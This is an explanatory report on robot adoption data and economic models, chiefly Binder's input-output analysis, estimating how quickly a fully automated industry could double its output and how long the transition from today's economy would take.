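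Much of the recent growth is in China, which installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. The Federation's figures imply that installations in the rest of the world hardly changed. The Federation forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. There is no sign of an explosion in these numbers so far, but they are a poor test of Binder's argument because most of these robots repeat fixed movements and do not depend on advanced AI.

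Sales of mobile machines are growing faster. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, up 24%. Of these, 117,000 were transport and logistics robots, which carry goods around warehouses and other sites.

Shipments of humanoid robots have grown fastest, from a very small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Nobody has an exact count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a lower estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

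Few of these robots make anything. Counterpoint Research says 13% of the shipments were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 machines. Factories probably installed over 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months. More than 60% of the humanoids went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Robot companies take the shortage of training data seriously enough to buy robots just to collect it.

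By contrast, the research firm Smart Analytics Global classes over 70% of shipments in the same period as industrial or commercial, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. "Commercial" could include shop assistants and robots hired out for shows, so its disagreement with Counterpoint Research may be mainly about labels. Findings from the market research company IDC are closer to Counterpoint's. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports IDC's finding that 69% of humanoids went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

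Some humanoid robots work in factories. Counterpoint Research reports that two Chinese manufacturers, Longcheer (consumer electronics) and Joyson (car parts), have groups of Agibot's G2 robots on their production lines. Another robot maker, Galbot, announced successful tests at the battery company CATL. UBTECH says its Walker robots have gone into car, electronics, semiconductor and aircraft production. These are company claims or market reports based largely on them, and they don't give success rates, working speeds or how often a person had to step in.

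The American company Figure has published more detail than most. In November 2025 it said its humanoids had worked for over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Its targets were to place over 99% of parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift. This is the company's own account of one repetitive task with rigid parts, the kind of work Fang and colleagues expect robots to do best. Even 99% would be too low for a long production line without a good way to correct mistakes.

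Humanoid robots also have to compete with cheaper forms of automation. A factory that moves the same part to the same place all day usually doesn't need a robot that can walk. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists time per task, energy use and maintenance costs among the measures on which humanoids have to match existing machines.

Robots already help to make robots. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robot arms to make new ones for more than two decades, and Figure said in 2025 that it planned to use humanoids on its own production line. Both cases are far from robots copying themselves, because the chips, bearings, magnets and metals come from other factories and mines that need people. Forethought expects that many kinds of machine in many factories would together make all the parts of more such machines, and that no single robot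 will ever make a copy of itself.

### What a robot costs and how quickly it pays for itself

Binder expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars if manufacturers make it in the same numbers as cars, which use similar parts. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Koetsier reports that IDC put the average price at just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier.

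That average includes many small robots for shows and classrooms. Full-size industrial models can cost far more. UBTECH claims that it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and that they brought in 41% of its 2 billion yuan revenue (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, *UBTECH leads world in full-size*). That is about 760,000 yuan per robot, or more than $100,000, though the revenue may include software and installation.

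Binder then calculates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. If the robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it has to work for 1,000 hours. Working around the clock, it does that in 42 days.

The result depends heavily on the robot never stopping. A week has 168 hours, so the robot does the work of about four people with 40-hour jobs. In a factory that runs only 40 hours a week, the same perfect robot would take 25 weeks to pay for itself.

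A fuller calculation also allows for slow work, breakdowns and supervision. The saving per hour of the calendar is

*u* × (*sw* − *w*/*k* − *m*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the robot works, *s* its speed compared with a person, *w* the hourly cost of labour, *k* the number of robots that one person supervises, and *m* the cost of power, repairs and computing for each hour of work. The table starts with Binder's case and adds one difficulty at a time. The added values are illustrative, since robot makers publish too little to measure them. The last column uses a price closer to UBTECH's.

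| Assumptions, each added to those above | Saving per hour | Payback at $30,000 | Payback at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, around the clock | $30.00 | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Half human speed | $15.00 | 12 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Works 70% of the time | $10.50 | 17 weeks | 57 weeks |
| One supervisor for ten robots | $8.40 | 21 weeks | 71 weeks |
| $2 an hour for power, repairs and computing | $7.00 | 26 weeks | 85 weeks |

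A payback period of half a year is still excellent, and many companies would accept 85 weeks for equipment that lasts several years. Binder could therefore still be right that robot labour would be cheap, even with fairly large errors in his assumptions about speed and downtime.

The payback is more sensitive to supervision. If robots worked at half human speed and one person had to watch every two of them, that person's wage would cancel the whole saving, and the robots would never pay for themselves at any price. An improvement in reliability from 99% to 99.99% may look small in a laboratory, but it can determine whether one person supervises two robots or fifty.

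The payback time also depends on wages. Most buyers of humanoids are in China, where factory labour costs much less than $30 an hour. At $6 an hour, with everything else as in the bottom row, a $30,000 robot would save 28 cents an hour and take 12 years to pay for itself, by which time it would probably have worn out. Factories there have little financial reason to buy such a robot until it gets faster or cheaper to run, which fits with how few humanoids have gone into manufacturing so far.

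These calculations measure profit at today's wages, and profit is a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply. If robots became plentiful, competition among their owners would lower the price of the labour that robots replace. A robot would then take longer to earn back its cost, even though it did as much work as before.

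## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

The physical payback time of a robot, or any other equipment, is how long it must run to produce what was needed to make it. Unlike payback time in dollars, it doesn't depend on wages. If machines do all the work, the physical payback time of the whole stock of equipment limits how fast the economy can grow. Economists call this limit the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Governments already collect most of the figures needed to estimate this rate.

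### An economy with two goods

A hypothetical economy makes only machines and steel, and its machines need no workers. To make one machine a year, a factory needs one machine already in place and half a unit of steel. To make one unit of steel a year, a mill needs half a machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

In a simple example, a fully automated industry has 100 machines, of which 80 make machines and 20 make steel. In one year, the 80 build 80 new machines, using all 40 units of steel that the other 20 produce. Ten machines wear out that year, so the stock grows by 70.

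More generally, each machine produced per year ties up one machine in a factory and a quarter of a machine in a mill (0.5 × 0.5), or 1.25 machines in all. The growth rate is therefore

*g* = 1/1.25 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year

and the economy doubles in almost exactly a year.

The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of equipment. If 50 machines make machines and 50 make steel, the mills have far more capacity than the factories can use, and the stock grows by only 40 in the first year. If 90 make machines and 10 make steel, the factories run short of steel and the stock grows by 30. Owners can correct the mix by sending new machines to where they are scarce, but that takes time.

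Suppose the factories and mills also need robots, which add 10% to the equipment required everywhere. Robots are machines too, so the same factories make them. Producing one machine a year now takes 1.375 machines, so the growth rate falls to 1/1.375 − 0.1, or about 0.63, and the economy doubles in 13 months. If robots cost ten times as much, they double the equipment required, growth falls to 0.3 a year, and doubling takes 2.3 years. The cost of replacing workers slows growth substantially only once it approaches the cost of the other equipment.

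Owners could also run their equipment for more hours. A 50% increase for every machine in the original economy would raise growth to 1.1 a year, or to 1.05 if the machines also wore out 50% faster.

### From two goods to 398

A real economy makes millions of goods, and most of them go into making others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to track these connections. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could switch to war production. Today the US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into input-output tables.

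An input-output table by itself shows what industries use up, such as the steel in a car. To calculate growth, one also needs to know how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* arranges this information in three matrices, or grids of numbers:

- *A*, the inputs: how many dollars of each good an industry uses up per dollar of output.
- *B*, the capital: how many dollars' worth of each kind of equipment and building the industry must own per dollar of yearly output.
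- *D*, the depreciation: how many dollars' worth of each kind it must replace every year, again per dollar of output.

Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The three terms on the right are the materials that industries use up, the equipment that replaces worn-out equipment, and the equipment that adds to the stock. The equation can also be written as

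(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. This is an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix changes only by multiplying all of them by the same factor, and that factor is the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvector is the mix of industries that can grow without changing its proportions, and the largest eigenvalue is 1/*g*. Any other solution would have some industry producing a negative amount, which is impossible.

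The two-good economy provides a check. *A* has one nonzero entry, the 0.5 units of steel in each machine. *B* has two, the 1 machine needed per unit of machine output and the 0.5 machines needed per unit of steel output. *D* is a tenth of *B*. The largest eigenvalue is 1.43, so *g* is 1/1.43, or 0.7. The eigenvector has two units of machines for every unit of steel, the same ratio as the 80 to 40 found earlier.

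Von Neumann's model was more general than Binder's first calculation, which assumes each industry has only one production method, because it let an economy choose among several ways of making each good. As QuantEcon explains, von Neumann also proved that a growing economy of this kind has a rate that is both its growth rate and its interest rate. At that rate, no production method earns more than the interest on the resources it ties up. An economy growing at its maximum rate of 60% or 80% a year would therefore have an equally high interest rate, making it extremely expensive to wait a year for a return.

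### What the American tables give

Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set. They cover 402 industries, and Binder used the 398 that have a matching product category. The capital comes to about $34 trillion, with $27 trillion in private equipment and buildings and $7 trillion in roads, water systems and public power plants.

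The first result is a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. This assumes that labour is free and that every plant runs as much as it did when the government surveyed it.

Both assumptions are unrealistic, because robots and AI systems are not free and their owners would have no reason to limit them to human working hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore adds two industries, one making robot bodies and one running data centres, and recalculates growth for longer working hours.

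In the central case, a $30,000 robot works at human speed almost around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. Binder bases the computing needs of robot control and all office work on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

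The table gives annual growth rates for three levels of equipment use. The middle column is based on what manufacturers told the Census Bureau they could produce in a national emergency. At that level, plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

| What the calculation includes | Current hours | Day and night, with downtime | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
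| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute at central prices | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Robots and compute at ten times those prices | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Central prices, with higher mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| The same, with construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The middle one seems much the safer guide, because the last column assumes construction equipment runs nonstop, about four times the 40 hours a week that crews now work. With round-the-clock running and central prices, the economy doubles in ten and a half months. Higher mining and energy costs and construction lags lengthen that to 1.2 years. Any consumption would slow growth further.

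In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 to 18 months, before the deductions for mining and lags. Binder writes in the essay that such a rise would not change the growth rate significantly, but these figures do not support that.

Tenfold costs are also fairly plausible. A $100,000 robot that works at half human speed for 70% of the time costs about nine times as much per hour of human work as the robot in the central case. Carlsmith's range for the compute needed to match the brain runs up to about a hundred times the central estimate. A crude extrapolation from the table suggests that compute needs at the top of that range would reduce growth to below 0.2 a year, a doubling time of more than three years. This slowdown might not last long, because the cost of running AI of a given ability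 has been falling about tenfold a year. But a forecast of yearly doubling from the first day of full automation assumes that robots and AI workers are already cheap.

### How much trust the calculation deserves

The series consists of online posts, not peer-reviewed papers. Binder thanks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with all parts of the project and says that the appendices "were written with heavy AI assistance". The appendices contain the matrix method and the data sources, so a mistake there would affect the results. In May 2026 Binder revised the treatment of robots and compute to be more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

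A rough calculation without matrices gives a growth rate close to the central result of 0.61 in the table. In 2017 the United States produced about $20 trillion of goods and services with $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and infrastructure. If it could have turned all that output into more of these assets, their stock would have grown by about 0.59 a year, or a little over 0.5 after subtracting several percentage points for wear.

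Services such as haircuts and insurance can't be turned into machine tools. The matrices show what the economy would have to make instead, and they indicate that industries that make machines don't need much more equipment than average.

### The industries that would dominate

An economy growing at its maximum rate would make very different things from today's. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these shares of total output:

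| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries grow from a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Machinery's share grows 16-fold, because machines go into every factory, including the factories that make machines. The percentages are only a rough guide, because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal in such an economy.

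Robots and data centres together take up less than 2% of output. An automated economy therefore needs far more cranes, furnaces and machine tools than robot bodies, if the central price estimates are right.

This growth rate depends heavily on whether robots can put up buildings. Construction is the largest industry in the table and also one of the hardest to automate. Binder points out that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to the rate, since machines don't need them.

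### Assumptions that make the result too low

Every industry in the calculation keeps its 2017 methods but replaces its workers with robots and AI. Companies chose those methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low, so they bought a lot of long-lasting equipment to save labour. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and equipment would be scarce. A company would do better with simpler machines and more robots to operate them.

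American history suggests that the difference is large. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation with tables going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Over that period, factories have come to use fewer people and more equipment per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with a large crew and little machinery would be a poor investment at today's wages, but it might be a good one for an owner with cheap robots.

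The 2017 methods also include offices, car parks and driver's cabs that a fully automated industry wouldn't need, and the calculation leaves out any savings from producing in much larger quantities.

Coarse data probably lowers the result too. The same method gives 0.57 a year when Binder groups the US economy into 71 industries instead of 398. For round-the-clock running with robots and compute, it gives 0.71 with 71 industries and 0.79 with 398. Grouping lowers the result because it counts equipment that the growing economy doesn't need. For example, if the table has a single entry for pumps, which take little machinery to make, and yachts, which take a lot, every pump seems to require some of the yacht builder's machinery.

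### Assumptions that make the result too high

Full automation is by far the most important assumption. Robots have to do every necessary job in mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation, including repairs and awkward, easily overlooked tasks. Even a few jobs that only people can do would eventually limit the industry's growth.

The calculation does not estimate the probability that this will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little information about how likely it was.

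The way statisticians value equipment may also make growth look too fast. The Bureau of Economic Analysis lowers the value of a machine as it ages. A ten-year-old lathe might count for a third of its original price but still cut almost as much metal as when it was new. The tables would then understate how much equipment a given output requires, because a company that wants the same output has to buy a new lathe at full price.

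The effect could be large. In the two-good economy, suppose that the average machine has lost a third of its value but none of its ability to produce. The real requirement is then 1.875 new machines per unit of machine output instead of 1.25, and the growth rate falls from 0.7 to 1/1.875 − 0.1, or about 0.43. Equipment loses some productive ability with age, so this example exaggerates the problem for the economy as a whole.

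Wear is a smaller issue. Binder assumes that equipment wears out with age, regardless of use. If it wore out in proportion to use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with round-the-clock running and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week.

The treatment of specialised equipment is more worrying. The tables list purchases for 398 industries, but figures for how much equipment an industry owns exist for only about 70 broad groups, so every industry in a group gets the group's average. Chip fabs are assumed to have as much equipment per dollar of output as plants that assemble circuit boards, though chipmaking is one of the most equipment-intensive industries. Makers of chip-printing machines get the average for all machinery makers, including those that make lawnmowers and air conditioners.

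How much this matters depends on how large these industries are. Suppose chips and the tools to make them account for 2% of the growing economy's equipment in the tables, but really need five times as much. Total equipment then rises by 8%, which would reduce growth in the two-good economy from 0.7 to about 0.64. So a large mistake about chips changes the overall rate only slightly, provided automation doesn't need much more compute than the central case assumes. The mistake would matter much more for estimating how soon a particular number of chips could be available.

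### Assumptions that could go either way

Prices by themselves don't affect the growth rate, even though the calculation adds up steel and lathes in dollars and prices would change a lot. A price works like a unit of measurement, and the growth rate is the same in pounds as in kilograms. Suppose that a machine in the two-good economy costs $2 and a unit of steel $1. A dollar's worth of machines then needs 25 cents' worth of steel, and a dollar's worth of steel output needs a dollar's worth of machines. Each dollar of yearly machine output therefore ties up $1.25 of machines, and growth is still 0.7.

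This holds only if a dollar buys the same thing for every customer. One company may spend its "machinery" dollar on a simple conveyor belt and another on part of a precision grinder. The 398 categories are narrow enough to limit this problem in most industries, but not to remove it. The error could raise or lower the result, depending on whether machine builders need more demanding versions of each product than the average customer.

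The calculation also assumes no foreign trade. The United States imports many of its most advanced chips and a large share of its machine tools, but the calculation treats them as made domestically, using the methods of American companies in the same category. This could make growth look too fast if the foreign product is harder to make, or too slow if the foreign producer is more efficient. The assumption is more reasonable for the whole world, or for a large group of countries that can make everything they need.

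### Other estimates of about a year

Other rich countries give similar results. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), using less detailed tables that divide each economy into 45 industries. The average growth rate is 0.54 a year, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data look unreliable. Germany is slowest at 0.39 and France fastest at 0.68, so doubling times range from about one year to 1.8 years. The United States figure is 0.54 on these tables and 0.61 on the detailed ones.

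The comparison makes it unlikely that the result comes from an oddity in the American tables. But it can't reveal errors that all the countries share, such as undervaluing old equipment.

Other methods also give roughly a year. Forethought tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour, the number of robots could at first double on the order of once a year. A commenter on a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also got about a year for a human-staffed machine shop that makes its own equipment, using what they called a much cruder analysis.

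Hanson's doubling time of 18 months is less relevant than it looks, because growth in that model depends on computers getting cheaper, while Binder assumes no technological progress. It is also sensitive to the model's parameters. It falls to less than six months if the weights of labour, computers and other capital are 20% higher and general technological progress is slowed enough to keep growth before machine intelligence about the same.

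As a further check, Binder uses work by Epoch AI, which studied the supply chains for robot parts and found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand were very strong. These figures show that the robot industry can expand quickly while the rest of the economy supplies it with steel, chips and electricity. They are weaker evidence of how fast all those suppliers can grow together.

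The economists Trammell and Korinek don't give a doubling time, but they find that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone except the commenter assumes that machines can do all or nearly all of the work, and because the researchers know one another's research. Davidson, for example, co-wrote Forethought's estimate and commented on Binder's drafts.

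A more independent test would be a country that had plenty of workers and reinvested much of its output, and China came closest. For about three decades it invested around 40% of its output, hundreds of millions of people were available to leave farming for factories, and its economy grew by roughly 10% a year. If equipment can copy itself at 0.61 a year when labour is free, reinvesting 40% of output should give growth of about 20% a year, roughly twice China's rate.

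China's growth may have fallen short of the calculated maximum because skilled workers and experienced managers were scarce even when farm workers were not, and because much of the investment went into flats and railways, which do little to produce more machines. An automated economy might avoid both problems. Even so, China's record suggests that actual growth could be well below the maximum, perhaps by a factor of two, though it gives no reason to think the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten.

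### Fast growth without acceleration

The growth rate in this calculation is constant because it depends only on the three matrices, which do not change as the economy grows. The total elasticity is exactly one, as expected with full automation and fixed technology.

At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, output would become about 365 times as large in ten years if raw materials did not run out, and the growth rate would stay the same. The rate would rise only if the matrices improved as the economy grew.

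The calculation also keeps AI capability fixed, so the only feedback loop is machines making more machines. AI systems replace workers, and chip production grows along with everything else, but the extra compute doesn't lead to better AI or better factories.

Even without that feedback, the growth rate matters for AI because it shows how long compute could keep expanding. Spending on AI chips has recently grown by about 70% a year, a continuous rate of about 0.53. An automated economy growing at 0.59 would increase its chip output only slightly faster, and without the yearly improvement in chips that buyers get now. But today's growth relies on AI taking money, factory space and electricity from other uses, which can't continue for many years. An economy that copies its chip plants, power stations and steel mills together could maintain the pace for much longer.

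## How long the change from today's economy would take

Today's economy could not start doubling every year even if robots could do every job tomorrow. It makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal, so the robots would first have to build up the industries that supply all the others.

A variation on the earlier two-good economy shows how long this can take. Suppose that only 16 of its 100 machines make machines and steel, and that the other 84 make consumer goods. The 16 produce 12.8 new machines a year, but ten wear out, so the stock grows by only 2.8 a year at first. If people go on consuming the same amount, and every extra machine goes into making machines and steel, the number of machines doing that work after *t* years is

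12 + 4*e*^(0.7*t*)

The whole stock takes 4.7 years to double, another 1.5 years to double again and 1.2 more to double a third time. Its growth rate rises from under 3% a year towards 70%, even though technology and AI capability stay the same. Growth speeds up only because the economy is changing its mix of equipment, and it stops speeding up once the mix is right.

### A formula for the first doubling

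A slightly more general calculation treats the automated industry as a separate sector that starts from nothing. It reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows at the rate *r*. It also receives a share *i* of the old economy's yearly output, *Y*, as investment from outside. Its capital therefore grows by

d*K*/d*t* = *rK* + *iY*

and after *t* years it has

*K* = (*iY*/*r*)(*e*^(*rt*) − 1)

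If each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital, the automated sector produces *K*/*k* a year. Total output has doubled when this equals *Y*, assuming that the old economy stays the same size. Setting *K* equal to *kY* gives the time to the first doubling:

*t* = ln(1 + *rk*/*i*)/*r*

About 13% of American GDP now goes into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. Most of the rest of GDP would be useless to an automated factory, so 13% is a rough upper limit on *i*. The growth rate *r* is about 0.6 a year if labour is free, and *k* is about 3 for the United States if housing counts as capital. With these values, *rk*/*i* is 13.8, and the first doubling takes 4.5 years.

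| Share of GDP invested in the automated sector | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 26% | 5.0 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |

In the middle column, cutting the investment share from 13% to 0.1% makes the first doubling take less than three times as long. Outside investment matters mainly at the start, because the sector's own output soon becomes much larger. Halving *i* delays the first doubling by at most one doubling time of the automated sector, about 14 months when *r* is 0.6. Halving *r* delays it by about two and a half years at the 13% share and ten years at 0.1%. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the investment share, though the difference is smaller when the investment share is high.

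Investors have already put more than 1% of GDP into AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology companies made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high, or about 2.5% of American GDP. If the same share went into automated industry, the formula would give a first doubling in about seven years. They also warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match, so this level of spending might not last long enough for that doubling.

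The formula makes the change look easier than it would be, because it assumes that outside investment arrives in the form the new sector needs. Much of that 13% currently goes to houses and office buildings, and a construction firm can't switch from building flats to making lathes. But a sector without housing needs less capital. With *k* at 1.7, the American ratio of capital to output excluding housing, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

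### The sector-by-sector model

Binder deals with the mismatch by modelling 71 American industries separately. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry makes and which industries get new equipment. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows or use materials that other industries haven't made. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today.

The planner's final goal has very little effect on what to expand for most of the period. Someone who wants as much electricity as possible in ten years should spend most of that time expanding whatever expands fastest, then switch to building power stations near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey should take the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route.

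The table shows how long the utilities industry, which is mostly electricity, would take to reach two, four and eight times its present output. These times exclude construction lags.

| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current working hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and compute at central prices, current hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
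| The same, running day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Electricity is a good measure of the size of the whole economy because every industry needs it. It is also the slowest of the important industries to expand. Machinery and metals can double within months because they are small today and can draw on most of the economy's resources. Power generation takes longer because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output.

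The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, because by then the economy has most of the heavy industry it needs. The third takes 1.1 to 1.5 years, close to the one-year doubling time at maximum growth.

Tearing down unwanted shops and offices for their parts would save a few months at most. American buildings and equipment are worth roughly $50 trillion, but much of that is housing, which is poorly suited to manufacturing, and people are using most of the rest.

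Construction lags make a bigger difference. The next table assumes round-the-clock running and varies the average lag and the savings rate (the largest share of output that owners may invest). Each cell gives the time to the first doubling of utilities output, then the time to the second.

| Savings rate | No lag | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, 3.8 years | 4.1, 6.0 years | 5.6, 7.8 years |
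| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 years | 4.3, 6.6 years | 5.8, 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 years | 5.3, 8.5 years | 6.7, over 10 years |

With lags of up to half a year and plausible savings, the first doubling takes four to five years. Binder uses round figures of four years for the first doubling of electricity and two more for the second.

Lags of half a year or less may be realistic once robot crews can build day and night, but people will have to build the first robot factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI study, puts the time to build a new factory at six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint, and at two years or more in most Western countries. Chip plants and power stations often take longer. For the first few years, the column for a one-year lag therefore seems more realistic, and even that may be optimistic outside China.

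These are also the best results that could be achieved by a planner who controls the whole economy, knows from the first day that full automation works, and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to find out whether automation works and which factories to build. A steelmaker won't double its capacity before orders arrive or prices rise, and its customers then have to wait for the new furnaces. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Factories might even hire more people for a while.

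Growth models that assume an ideal investor can predict change far too early. The podcast notes *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* discuss GATE, a model in which one representative person makes the main saving and investment decisions for the economy. Its default scenario had world output growing 23% in 2027, compared with a normal rate of about 3%. Nothing in 2026 suggests a jump of that size. But GATE also predicts how quickly AI learns to do people's jobs, so the error may come from that prediction rather than from how its investor behaves.

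The transition could be shorter because, by the time full automation arrived, companies would probably already have bought many robots and built more power stations and chip plants than existed in 2017.

Judging by history, a first doubling in about five years looks difficult but not absurd. China roughly doubled its electricity generation between 2000 and 2006 with human workers and ordinary power stations. The United States has never done anything similar from such a large base. If nothing blocks construction, six to eight years after full automation seems a safer guess for a rich country than four or five.

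### How much output owners would reinvest

Every machine that makes furniture is one that doesn't make machines, so the speed of the change also depends on how much people consume. Economists usually approach this question with a rule that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving. In its modern form, people save until their consumption grows at the rate

(*R* − *δ*)/*η*

where *R* is the return on investment, *δ* measures their impatience, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. A high return rewards saving. But people who expect to be far richer next year have less reason to go without today, and a high *η* makes this second effect stronger.

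An economy that could grow at 0.7 a year by reinvesting everything has an *R* of 0.7. With *δ* at 0.02, the rule's results vary widely across values of *η* that economists consider reasonable.

| *η* | Share of output reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.0 year |
| 2 | 49% | 2.0 years |
| 4 | 24% | 4.1 years |

The theory therefore can't determine how much people would save. It also treats society as one household, although a few companies might own an automated industry, and their shareholders could consume only a small part of its output. Taxes that shared the output more widely would probably raise consumption.

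Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both its total output and the goods and services people received would double every 20 months, so consumers would not have to wait long for their share. They would also have plenty of uses for it, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

During the transition, raising the savings rate above about 70% doesn't make the 71-industry model grow faster, because factories that make machinery and metals can't expand quickly enough to use the extra investment.

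Binder thinks that reinvesting half of output is a cautious estimate, because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.7 a year if they reinvested all their output. If one reinvested 80% and the other 50%, the first would be nearly three times as large as the second after five years. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with Binder, competition makes a country's decision to restrain its growth unstable.

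This argument applies most strongly to governments that expect a war and companies competing for a market. It is weaker for an elected government whose voters have just lost their jobs and can see what the machines produce. The pressure also depends on both sides noticing the gap while it is still small. In peacetime, a figure between 30% and 60% looks more likely than 90%, and it would still allow fast growth once heavy industry was in place.

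### Building the first robots

In the 71-industry model with round-the-clock operation, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so production would have to increase by a very large factor to match the model.

Their study examines what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create almost unlimited demand at the end of 2027. They assume factories would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" three years later, and 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

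Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, are the part most likely to run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and more dexterous hands could triple that number. If humanoid makers bought the entire output of the scarcest types, existing plants could supply about 500,000 robots a year. But making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, and according to the study, a 10- to 30-fold expansion is plausible if demand is strong enough.

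Assembly plants look like less of a problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and at most 120,000 to run them. Those are small numbers for a large industrial country. Car makers could also convert existing plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States.

The study's figures are for yearly production, while the model's are for robots already in use. To compare them, suppose production grows steadily from 200,000 to 10 million a year over three years and then doubles in the fourth. Factories would have built about 22 million humanoids by the end of that year, roughly the number the model requires. If production reached only 3 million a year in the third year, the total would be about 7 million. The model therefore depends on a rate that the study calls plausible, not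 the lower one it calls clearly achievable.

The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human engineers and workers throughout and leave out robots that build robots. Useful robots also don't have to be humanoid.

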